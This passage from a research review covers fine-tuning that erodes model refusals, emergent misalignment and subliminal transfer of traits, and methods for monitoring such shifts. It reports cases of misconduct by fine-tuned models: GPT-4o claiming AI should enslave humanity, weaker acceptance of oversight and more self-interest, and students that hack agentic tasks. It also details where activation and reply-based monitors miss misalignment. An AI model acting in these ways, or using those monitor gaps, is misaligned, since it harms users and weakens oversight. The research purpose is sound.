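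| Constraint without warmup | 23.1%, 50.2 | 2.0%, 98.6 | 3.1%, 37.2 |
| Constraint with warmup | 3.2%, 50.1 | 3.2%, 98.5 | 2.0%, 37.4 |

Together the two changes preserve nearly all refusals, and the paper presents this in its main results as evidence for the constraint. But on harmless data, warmup alone does almost as well, and on SAMSum the constraint alone has no effect. Qi and colleagues say the safety gain comes mostly from the constraint. That is true in two of their three tests with data designed to undo refusals, but in the third, warmup alone cut harmful answers from 79.5% to 44.8%, while the constraint alone cut them only to 69.6%. The results on the three harmless datasets don't support the claim either.

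Only the result on SQL Create Context, where the constraint worked by itself, directly supports the claim that the first tokens are responsible. The failure on SAMSum is compatible with that claim, because the constraint has no effect until the model has changed, and most of the damage happened within ten steps. The success of warmup doesn't confirm the claim, because a lower learning rate slows the change at every position equally. For a developer, lowering the learning rate is simpler than adopting a new loss function. Guan and colleagues also found less harm at lower learning rates, and Gemma, which kept its refusals, had trained at the lower of the two rates that Qi and colleagues used.

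Another comparison shows that the later tokens matter more for the task. When the strong setting of 2 was applied at every position, the rate of harmful answers stayed between 2.0% and 2.6%, but the SAMSum score dropped to 42.5 and GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%. Applying the strong constraint only near the start avoids most of this drop in task performance.

Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2 to return to a refusal even after the first words of a harmful answer. This should make the model's refusals less vulnerable when fine-tuning changes how its responses begin. After standard fine-tuning without warmup, the model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests when fine-tuned on SAMSum, 3.8% on SQL Create Context and 0.9% on GSM8K, with task scores as good as before. Bach and colleagues applied the same training to Llama-2 before fine-tuning it on Dolly, and their safety measure was 4.4 afterwards,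 compared with 21.4 without the extra training. (They call it a rejection rate but treat lower values as better, so it presumably counts harmful answers.) Both results are consistent with the idea that fine-tuning weakens refusals by changing the first tokens, although extra training on refusals of any kind might also have helped.

Li and colleagues tried the bluntest intervention, a loss mask over the first five tokens of every reply. Refusals improved compared with standard fine-tuning, but performance on the task declined, because those tokens also carry information that the model needs. They therefore scored every token separately and masked the worst 10%. The score uses the degraded model and a third model that they had trained on useful data:

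$$S(y_t)=\log p_{\text{degraded}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{useful}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A token scores high if the degraded model expects it and the useful model doesn't. The evaluation had GPT-4o choose between each model's reply and that of a model with standard fine-tuning, so 50% means no difference. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| What training leaves out | Preferred on HEx-PHI | Preferred on the task |
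|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 65.0% | 48.0% |
| Whole examples, chosen by an earlier method | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| Tokens with the highest scores | 87.5% | 68.4% |

Averaging the token scores over each example and dropping whole examples gave substantially worse results. That supports selection by token, and it is another case in which an average over a reply discards useful information. The experiment is weaker evidence about accidental loss of refusals, because the degraded model learned from the same collection of harmful conversations that supplied the harmful fifth of the training set. The score may therefore largely reflect where a token came from. Removing random tokens also appeared to help on HEx-PHI, but the advantage disappeared on Llama-2 (a 49.2% win rate), so small differences in these win rates may be noise.

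Wang and colleagues localised refusals by word instead of by position. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reply to harmful requests. For every token in the vocabulary, they computed how much more probability the chat model gave it than the base model did, averaged over all positions. They used the 50 tokens with the largest difference as their safety tokens. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "but", as expected, and also "or" and the comma. Averaging over positions favours tokens that occur throughout a reply, so the list probably mixes words that affect whether the model refuses with words that are only part of the style of a refusal.

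They then changed the scores of these tokens while the Qwen2.5-7B base model wrote its replies:

| Change during generation | Harmful answers, 50 safety tokens | Harmful answers, 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Logits raised by 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Tokens excluded | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Raising the safety tokens prevented nearly all harmful answers, while raising random tokens did not. The evidence that the model needs these particular tokens is weaker. Excluding them raised the rate of harmful answers by eight points, with a standard error of about five points if the test used about 200 prompts, as the half-point steps in the results suggest. The model could apparently refuse using other words much of the time.

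They added a fine-tuning penalty that keeps the model's probabilities for the safety tokens close to the original ones. On the harmless news data, the penalty left the rate of harmful answers between 1.0% and 6.0% on the three benchmarks, slightly below the original model's, and lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. Standard fine-tuning had caused no clear loss on these data, so this result couldn't show that the penalty prevents one.

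In the informative runs, where Wang and colleagues had made a tenth of the data harmful, standard fine-tuning led to harmful answers on 83.7% of the requests in one benchmark. A penalty on the whole vocabulary reduced this to 36.7%, restricting it to the 50 tokens gave 25.9%, and giving the highest-ranked tokens more weight gave 18.9%. The rate fell to 6.7% when they kept the same choice of tokens but blended the reference model's predictions with those it makes when it can't see the user's request. They did this because a harmful request followed by the start of a harmful answer weakens the reference model's own tendency to refuse. Task accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 89.3% throughout. Choosing the right tokens therefore helps, but the penalty's effect also depends on the quality of the reference probabilities.

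## Bad advice in one field and misconduct in others

The models in the previous section became more willing to help with harmful requests. Training a model on harmful answers in one narrow field can also make it misbehave on harmless prompts unrelated to that field. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that the assistant didn't mention. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions on other subjects about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some answers it claimed that AI should enslave humanity. When the researchers presented the same code as teaching material in the training data, the wider misconduct largely disappeared, so the code alone doesn't explain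 it.

Most later studies copied their scoring. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge model that rates each reply from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. The scoring excludes refusals, unrelated code and replies with coherence below 50, then counts remaining replies with alignment below 30 as misaligned. The rate is calculated from only the remaining replies, so 5 misaligned replies out of 72 give a rate of 6.9% if all 72 are usable but 8.3% if 12 are excluded.

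### A persona feature in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports the same effect in many other fields. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ten quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on correct answers didn't have this effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong information or vulnerable code also made the reasoning model o3-mini misaligned, and the effect was strongest in a version without refusal training.

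The researchers then looked for the change in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it reads and writes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature became notably more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers than after fine-tuning on correct ones. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so the researchers called it the misaligned persona.

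Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned replies, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature causes misalignment. However, subtracting it removed almost all the misconduct from the model trained on insecure code but much less from one trained on bad legal advice, so the feature is probably only part of the explanation. Adding enough of the direction to cause misalignment also made some replies incoherent or cut them short.

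The shift was easy to reverse. Thirty training steps on 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0%. OpenAI proposes using such features as an early warning during training, but its summary of the study gives no false-alarm rate.

### What the loss showed

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the training loss could reveal the shift. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets and measured the misalignment rate every ten steps. They called a checkpoint dangerous if the rate exceeded 6%. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the loss on four of the datasets, then tested it on the other three.

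The loss missed 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 15.9% of the safe ones. Of its 40 false alarms, 24 came from runs on number sequences with negative associations, which never made these models misaligned. (Traits can also pass from one model to another through numbers without such associations, as the next section describes.)

The AUROC doesn't depend on the 6% cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and using the loss gave 0.763. Some of that advantage may reflect only training time, because the loss falls and misalignment rises over a harmful run.

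In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 models with a lower loss on the narrow training data tended to give less harmless answers to unrelated questions. They also tried learning-rate schedules that might lead to a different solution, but none produced a much more harmless model at a similar or lower loss. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* offers a possible reason: a generally misaligned model reaches a lower loss on the narrow data than one that misbehaves only in that field.

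Validation loss can be just as misleading, since choosing the checkpoint with the lower loss can mean choosing the more misaligned model. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on bad medical advice, one on every token and the other with selected tokens masked. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss, on 200 held-out bad answers. The copy trained on every token had a perplexity of 6.3 (1.84 nats per token) and gave misaligned answers to 8.6% of unrelated questions. The masked copy had a higher perplexity, 12.5 (2.53 nats), but gave misaligned answers to only 0.4%.

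The loss contains some information about the shift. But it falls in the same way whether or not the training answers are correct, so a falling loss shows only that the model is learning those answers.

### Which words carry the signal

TAME (Token Attribution and Masking for Emergent misalignment) is a method for finding the training tokens linked to the shift. Masud and Parvez started from a Llama-3.1-8B model that other researchers had made misaligned by training it on bad medical advice. They scored 409,330 response tokens from 6,849 training examples.

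Because the misaligned model is a LoRA fine-tune, its training amounts to a separate update $\Delta\theta$. Adding a fraction $\lambda$ of that update to the original weights $\theta_0$ gives a model partway between the two checkpoints. If $\ell_i(\lambda)$ is that model's log-probability for training token $i$, the two scores are

$$s_{\text{total}}(i)=\ell_i(1)-\ell_i(0),\qquad s_{\text{local}}(i)=\frac{\ell_i(0.25)-\ell_i(0)}{0.25}$$

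The local score approximates the dot product between the token's gradient and the whole weight update, without needing a backward pass. The total score is the fall in loss on that token, and its average over all tokens equals the fall in mean loss. TAME therefore uses the same quantity as the training dashboard but doesn't average it.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "completely" in a 60-token answer from 2% to 40%. The word's score is $\ln 20=3.0$ nats. If the other 59 tokens each gain 0.05 nats, the mean loss falls by only 0.1 nats, and half of that fall comes from "completely".

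The real scores were less concentrated than this. The top 1% of tokens held 9.6% of the total positive score, the top 5% held 32.4% and the top 10% held 50.5%. Medical terms make up 2.9% of the training tokens but only 0.44% of the score within the top 1%. Words that express certainty, play down a risk or generalise, such as "perfectly", "just" and "usually", make up 5.3% of the tokens but 12.9% of that score. Masud and Parvez suggest that misalignment may depend more on unwarranted confidence than on wrong medical content.

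However, scores also tend to be higher for words that were more improbable under the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Among words of similar probability, confident words were still overrepresented in Llama, typically by a factor of 1.86. In a Qwen model the factor was only 1.10, and it fell to 0.77 after a further correction for differences between answers. The finding about confidence therefore applies to one model family at most.

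#### Masking the highest scores

In the last stage, they fine-tuned new, smaller models on the same text. One run left the top-scoring 40% of tokens out of the loss, and another left out a random 40%. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to eight non-medical questions, with 100 samples of each:

| Tokens in the loss | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
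| All | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| All but a random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| All but the top-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The runs in the last two rows trained on the same number of tokens, so token exposure can't explain the difference between them. But the top mask removed much more of the training signal than the random mask did, because high-scoring tokens are mostly those on which the original model had a high loss. The model trained with the top mask may have stayed aligned mainly because it learned less. Masking low-scoring tokens with equally high loss would test this explanation.

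Masud and Parvez argue that the model still learned the medical content. Compared with the random mask, the top mask raised perplexity by a factor of 3.7 on confident words but only 1.3 on medical terms. This shows that the model could predict medical vocabulary, but not that it gave the advice it had trained on, and they sampled replies only to non-medical questions. The result also doesn't test the idea about confidence, because a mask over 40% of the text covers far more than confident words. They ran each condition once.

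### Monitoring activations during training

TAME needs a finished fine-tune, whereas Nghiem and colleagues' trait-space monitoring checks each checkpoint during training. The method first defines a direction in the original model's activations for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts that tell the model to show the trait and five that tell it to do the opposite. They combined each prompt with 30 questions and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply. The trait's direction $d_t$ is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts, scaled to length 1.

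At each checkpoint, the new model reads 115 neutral prompts without writing replies. If $\bar h_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{new}}$ are the average activations before and after training, the movement along trait $t$ is

$$\Delta s_t=(\bar h_{\text{new}}-\bar h_{\text{old}})\cdot d_t$$

These seven numbers, divided by the length of $\bar h_{\text{old}}$, go into a random forest that predicts the misalignment rate. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%. (Methods described later compare activations on unrelated text without choosing traits beforehand.)

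The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three datasets that the monitor was not trained on: the number sequences, risky financial advice, and subtly wrong medical, legal and security advice. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones. Its AUROC is 0.989 in the abstract and main results but 0.990 in an appendix table covering the same checkpoints, presumably because of rounding.

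This test was easier than everyday use would be. The number sequences, which supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints, barely changed the models' activations. The monitor's training data also included bad medical advice, which resembles the other two test datasets. When the researchers removed all harmful-advice datasets from the training data, the monitor still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed a dataset of reckless sports stories, it missed 68.0%, because few or no dangerous training examples then remained for most of the models.

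They also ran a stricter comparison, in which each model trained either on reckless sports stories or on safety-conscious answers to the same prompts. The misalignment rate reached 7.4% to 26.4% with the reckless stories and stayed below 0.5% with the others. In Llama, the harmless stories moved the activations 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but the monitor still predicted a safe model from the pattern across the seven traits. The table shows how well it worked here and under other conditions:

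| Condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Three new datasets | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Same datasets, trait prompts reworded | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Reckless and harmless sports stories | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| All weights trained instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
| Qwen with 14 billion parameters, monitor from smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Same Qwen model, monitor refitted to it | 16.4% | 0% |
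| Start from an already misaligned model | 100% | 0% |

Low false-alarm rates mean little in the rows where the monitor never raised an alarm. The last row matters for a developer who fine-tunes a model from an unknown source, because the monitor measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and assumes that the starting point is safe. Refitting didn't solve that problem.

The monitor also gives little early warning. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the behaviour crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous.

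The choice of directions helped, since seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints. But the trait names shouldn't be taken too literally, because the honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% and the most useful traits differed between models. A single direction for an "evil" persona, adapted from earlier work, missed 3.7% but raised false alarms on 25.5% of safe checkpoints.

### Measuring the shift from replies alone

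Because outside evaluators usually can't read a model's activations, Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses only the model's replies and calculates how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, on 6,000 medical questions. He kept the number of examples the same and varied the share with harmful answers from 0% to 100%.

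Kaplan tested whether the models would turn down resources or powers that their task didn't require, and whether they would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these two tests had 30 questions in six wordings. A third test used 35 harmful requests. A separate model classified each reply as aligned or not. Kaplan defines drift as the aligned rate of the fine-tuned model minus that of a reference model, in percentage points. His reference model was trained on correct answers to the same questions. Training on correct advice alone had reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points, so a comparison with the model before fine-tuning would have mixed that effect with the effect of bad advice.

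#### How much the test could miss

Every model answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers. Any difference between them is noise, because the model is the same. He resampled whole questions rather than single replies to estimate the standard error (SE), since six wordings of one question don't give six independent results. From this he calculated

$$\text{minimum detectable drift}=(1.96+0.84)\,\mathrm{SE}=2.8\,\mathrm{SE}$$

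The 1.96 keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drift of that size. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

When a comparison finds no drift, he also reports an equivalence bound, $\max(|L|,|U|)$, where $L$ and $U$ are the ends of the 90% confidence interval. For Qwen with reasoning switched on and 75% harmful training data, the measured drift in the test of self-interest was −1.2 points and the bound was 3 points. A fall of 2 points could therefore have gone unnoticed, but a fall of 10 is very unlikely. The bound doesn't account for differences of up to about 3 points between the servers that ran the models.

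The same calculation shows that some published evidence is weak. Reported misalignment rates in open models are often below 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model. A test with only eight questions can't provide that many, because repeated replies to the same question aren't independent. TAME's eight questions are enough to detect a drop from 8.6% to 0.4%, but not a small difference between two masks.

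#### Drift that reasoning hides

The bound applies only to the setting Kaplan tested, and switching off reasoning changed the result completely. The first three rows of the table give the drift in self-interest. The last row gives the movement along the power-seeking direction in Qwen's activations, as a share of the movement at 100% harmful data. He measured this movement with Nghiem and colleagues' code.

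| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen, power-seeking direction | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

Exposure to harmful answers predicted the drift well with reasoning off, but with the same weights and reasoning on, exposure up to 75% predicted almost nothing. At 75% exposure, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 20.9 points to 4.7. Meaningless filler of the same length also appeared to hide some of the drift, but less of it, and this result is uncertain.

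Kaplan found little sign that the model planned misconduct in its reasoning and then concealed it. He suggests either that training on answers without reasoning mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first, or that reasoning gave its earlier safety training more influence. Repeating the fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation.

Kaplan read the activations while the model processed the prompt, with reasoning switched off. The activations showed drift that did not appear in the answers when the model reasoned, but they also shifted after harmless training. Training on correct advice alone moved Qwen along the power-seeking direction without making its behaviour less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful content. This doesn't show that the trait-space monitor fails, since it uses all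 seven directions and learns from labelled runs, but a reading on one direction needs to be compared with a matched harmless run.

#### Why one overall score would have hidden it

Before the main experiments, Kaplan tested Qwen, with reasoning turned on, across seven kinds of conduct, including sycophancy and truthfulness. After training only on harmful advice, the overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so the test found no clear change. But the rate fell by about 18 points on self-interest questions and by about 16 on questions about accepting oversight, though the second result was borderline.

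If the seven kinds of conduct count equally and five don't change, falls of 18 and 16 points in the other two lower the overall score by only 4.9 points, which is well within the interval. Averaging over kinds of behaviour causes the same problem as averaging the loss over tokens.

Picking the largest of seven changes exaggerates its size, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments. Self-interest fell by 12 points on these questions, which confirms the shift, though it was smaller than in the preliminary run. The evidence on the overall score comes only from the preliminary run.

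### Misaligned answers or leaks of the training topic

All these rates depend on what counts as misaligned. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post from a class project at Georgia Tech, argues that the usual scoring counts too many replies as misaligned. A model trained on risky financial advice may give more of it when a user asks an open question such as "What is your wish?" The judge marks the reply as misaligned, but the model may only be repeating its training topic where it doesn't belong. The post reserves the term "emergent misalignment" for a general change of character, such as hostility to people across many subjects.

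The students fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets and, using the original judge prompt, measured misalignment for several of them. Many of the flagged replies were merely out of place. A model trained on fiction answered a would-be scuba diver in the style of a rambling story, and models trained on structured output answered ordinary questions in database code. When the students described the training data to the judge and told it to discount such replies, the misalignment rates fell, leaving a trace on some kinds of question after training on finance and fiction.

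Jan, who had worked on the original study, replied in the comments that he had revised its judge prompt many times and checked by hand that it worked for GPT-4o. The prompt already excluded unrelated code, because models trained on code sometimes produce it for no reason, but that rule doesn't suit models trained on other data. He argued that even if leaked topics lead a study to report 15% instead of 5%, they matter little to whether the effect exists, but they matter a great deal when someone claims that one model is more misaligned than another.

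That distinction seems right, so the original finding can still hold despite the criticism, though some later comparisons may not. The revised judge also has a weakness because, as the post acknowledges, a reply can repeat the training topic and still be malicious. The judge also discounted poor medical advice from the finance model, even though this is at least partly a change outside the training topic.

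The criticism affects the trait-space monitor, which learned from the standard judge's labels. Nghiem and colleagues repeated the scoring with a different judge model, but it used the same instructions and could have made the same mistake. Their separate set of 140 prompts is a better check because it has its own scoring rules, and its results agreed with the monitor's on 96.4% of checkpoints. The sports experiment shows that a harmless topic isn't enough to produce high scores, though reckless sports advice could still appear in other answers.

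Kaplan's results are harder to explain as leaks. His questions are about the model's own conduct, and his main findings held when he excluded replies in which the model took no position on that conduct.

### Access, cost and false alarms

| Method | Access | Cost | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Training log | None | Missed 47.0%, false alarms 15.9% |
| Trait-space monitoring | Activations at every checkpoint | 115 prompts per checkpoint, plus labelled training runs | Missed 1.8%, false alarms 2.0% in the main test |
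| Disposition-drift instrument | Replies | 790 replies per model and setting, plus scoring | False alarms in 3 of 120 comparisons of a model with itself |
| TAME | Both sets of weights and the training data | Three passes over the data, plus retraining to test the result | No alarm to evaluate |

The monitor's and the instrument's error rates aren't directly comparable. The monitor's false alarms occurred in fine-tuned models with a misalignment rate below 6%, whereas the instrument's occurred when the model had not changed. The instrument also has no single miss rate, because the rate depends on the size of the drift and the number of questions.

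Trait-space monitoring reduces testing only for developers who fine-tune the same model often. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor to 12 training runs and tested behaviour at 13 checkpoints in each. Testing behaviour directly in the next 12 runs would have taken as many replies and judge calls, so the monitor reduces the total only from the thirteenth new run onwards. A developer with a single fine-tune would do better to sample replies, with reasoning both on and off, and compare them with replies from a model trained on harmless answers to the same questions.

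TAME is the only one of the four that identifies particular training tokens. It can't show whether a model has become misaligned, because any fine-tune makes some training tokens more likely and so produces a ranking. Its scores are useful once another test has found a shift, but only retraining without the highest-scoring tokens can show whether those tokens contributed to it.

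## Preferences passed on through unrelated data

Fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour even when the training data look entirely neutral, unlike the visibly bad advice in the previous section. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, an effect the researchers call subliminal learning.

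### The number experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models. It has four steps:

1. The teacher receives a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love cats." It then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
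3. The student, which is the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies by supervised fine-tuning.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and count the replies that name the teacher's animal.

Training on any numbers might change a model's preferences. To control for this, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained one student on numbers from a teacher with a neutral system prompt. Its activations hardly moved in the direction associated with the preference, while the other students' activations moved steadily along it.

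Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent transfer in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found transfer for only four animals. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals by varying the rank of the LoRA update. The table shows how often Qwen named the wolf after training with its default system prompt. Before training, it named the wolf in 8.9% of replies.

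| System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default Qwen prompt, as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| A prompt that calls the model ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |

The preference appears only in the first row. The 12.9% without a system prompt is probably the model's usual rate under that condition, because students trained with the ChatGPT prompt scored about the same there. When training and testing both used the ChatGPT prompt, the rate reached 97.9%. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model should therefore include the system prompt from training, because a strong preference may not show up without it.

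Nief et al. and Blank et al. both found no transfer when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA update, so the effect has been called a LoRA artefact. That conclusion may be too strong, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains models, and the effect also occurs in small image classifiers without LoRA.

Transfer is most reliable when the teacher and student come from the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that it can also happen between different models if the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects. That range may also give the teacher more chances to express its preference in the text itself.

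### Why copying numbers moves the preference

Cloud and colleagues proved a result about a single training step that explains why a shared starting model matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student share, and $\Delta_T$ the small change that gave the teacher its preference. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on number prompts with respect to its weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs on those prompts have shifted by $J\Delta_T$. The student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

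$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the preference has no effect on the teacher's numbers. If the teacher acquired its preference in one gradient step, $\Delta_T$ points in the direction that strengthens the preference. Moving that way strengthens it in the student too, whatever the prompts were about. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that the argument needs the same $J$ for both models, which a shared initialization guarantees.

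A model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Both start at 0. The model's output on number prompts is $a+b$, and its preference for owls is $b$. Raising the teacher's $b$ to 1 gives it a preference for owls and also raises its number output to 1. The student trains only on the number output. Its two weights have the same gradient, so gradient descent raises both to 0.5, although raising $a$ alone would also have matched the teacher's output. The student's loss is now zero, and it has acquired half of the teacher's preference for owls. A different model, whose number output depended only on weights unrelated to owls, could reach zero loss without acquiring any of the preference.

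The proof covers the first step from the shared start and, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains, doesn't guarantee that a long run stays aligned with the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studied a longer run in a small image classifier. The teacher was trained to recognise digits, and the student was trained only to match some of the teacher's unrelated outputs. The student still identified 55% of digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. The cosine similarity between the gradient of its training loss and the gradient for recognising digits was positive on 78% of steps, but averaged only 0.0075. The effect came from many steps with a slight bias in one direction, so a gradient proxy computed at one checkpoint could easily have scored the data as irrelevant to digits.

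Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, turned the argument into a test that doesn't require training the student. He computed the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's weight change. In small classifiers, the cosine had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the amount of transfer, but it wasn't a dependable test in pretrained language models.

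The argument also doesn't fit the number experiment exactly, because a teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student. Blank and colleagues explain this case. They found that the prompt acts roughly like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. They also found that students trained with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, acquired the preference, while students trained with plain gradient descent did not. Both groups reached a comparably low training loss, so the loss could not be used to identify which students had acquired the preference.

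### What token exposure reports

The filter has removed everything except numbers, so the token exposure $N_c$ is zero for words that name the animal. No search of the training data for the trait will find anything.

The same problem affects richer data and more serious behaviour. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) trained students on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The students named the teacher's favourite animal more often, by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. The increases were about the same (18.1 and 12.8 points) when the text contradicted the preference. A word count of that text would have found many mentions of the animal, but they expressed the opposite opinion. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used teachers that tended to hack in a task where the model acts as an agent. Their students, trained only on numbers, attempted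 to hack in 58.3% of episodes.

Leaving a word out of the loss doesn't reliably stop the transfer either. Madl masked a company's name throughout distillation, and the student's probability for that name still rose to 40% on average. The teacher had also raised the probability of tokens with similar word vectors. Those tokens stayed in the loss, and training on them raised the masked name's probability too, much as training on *remorse* also raised *guilt* in an earlier section. This effect doesn't require the teacher and student to start from the same model.

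Exposure is more useful when text is grouped by its source. In the number experiment, the biased teacher wrote all of the tokens that counted toward the loss. A developer who records which model wrote each example can measure that model's share of these tokens without knowing what it prefers, and can then test the model directly.

### Divergence tokens

The source of a dataset doesn't show which of its tokens carry the preference. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, looked for them by asking where a teacher with a different preference would have written something else. They call such a teacher counterfactual, because it writes none of the training data. The method goes through each reply as follows:

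1. Take a reply by the teacher that loves cats.
2. At every position, give the counterfactual teacher, which might love owls, the same prompt and the same earlier tokens.
3. Compare the token that each teacher considers most probable.
4. Mark the position if the cat teacher's choice is the token in the reply and the owl teacher's choice is different.

The marked positions are divergence tokens. According to the researchers' poster, they make up about 5% to 18% of the data. A divergence token usually isn't a decision token, since writing 6 instead of 7 in a list of arbitrary numbers doesn't decide anything a reader would notice.

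Schrodi and colleagues then changed the loss mask. Students still acquired the preference when only the divergence tokens counted towards the loss, but there was little or no transfer when only the other tokens counted. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation that the divergence tokens drive the transfer, particularly because the second group of students trained on most of the data.

The result makes sense for a teacher that always writes its most probable token. At an unmarked position, both teachers would have written the same token after the same prefix, so the token contains no information about which of them wrote it. Only the marked positions could therefore favour cats over owls.

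Other explanations fit less well. Blank and colleagues report that transfer persisted when Schrodi's group excluded numbers linked to certain animals in the model's output layer, which is evidence against those links as the cause. Nief and colleagues got their strongest transfer of the cat preference from a teacher that made no random draws, so transfer doesn't seem to depend on thousands of draws gradually revealing the teacher's exact probabilities.

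Small changes to the data can prevent the transfer. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts mostly suppressed it, even when the biased teacher did the paraphrasing. Mixing data from Qwen and Gemma teachers with the same preference usually suppressed it too. The mixing result fits the gradient argument better, since only one of the teachers shares the student's starting weights. It is hard to explain if the numbers contain a general code for cats, because data from the two teachers should then strengthen the preference.

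These results don't show that paraphrasing is a general remedy. Schrodi and colleagues changed the prompts, while Gisler and colleagues trained on paraphrased replies, which still passed on the preference.

### Harm avoidance learned from science questions

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, October 2026) applied the same method to ordinary distillation data, with each student starting from a different model than its teacher. Tang and Yen used 22 short scenarios that set a goal against a risk to people to train two versions of Qwen3-32B, one to accept the harm and the other to avoid it. On ManagerBench, a test in which an AI manager must choose between its goal and people's safety, the first avoided harm in 24.9% of cases and the second in 56.3%. Their scores for knowledge and for refusing harmful requests hardly changed.

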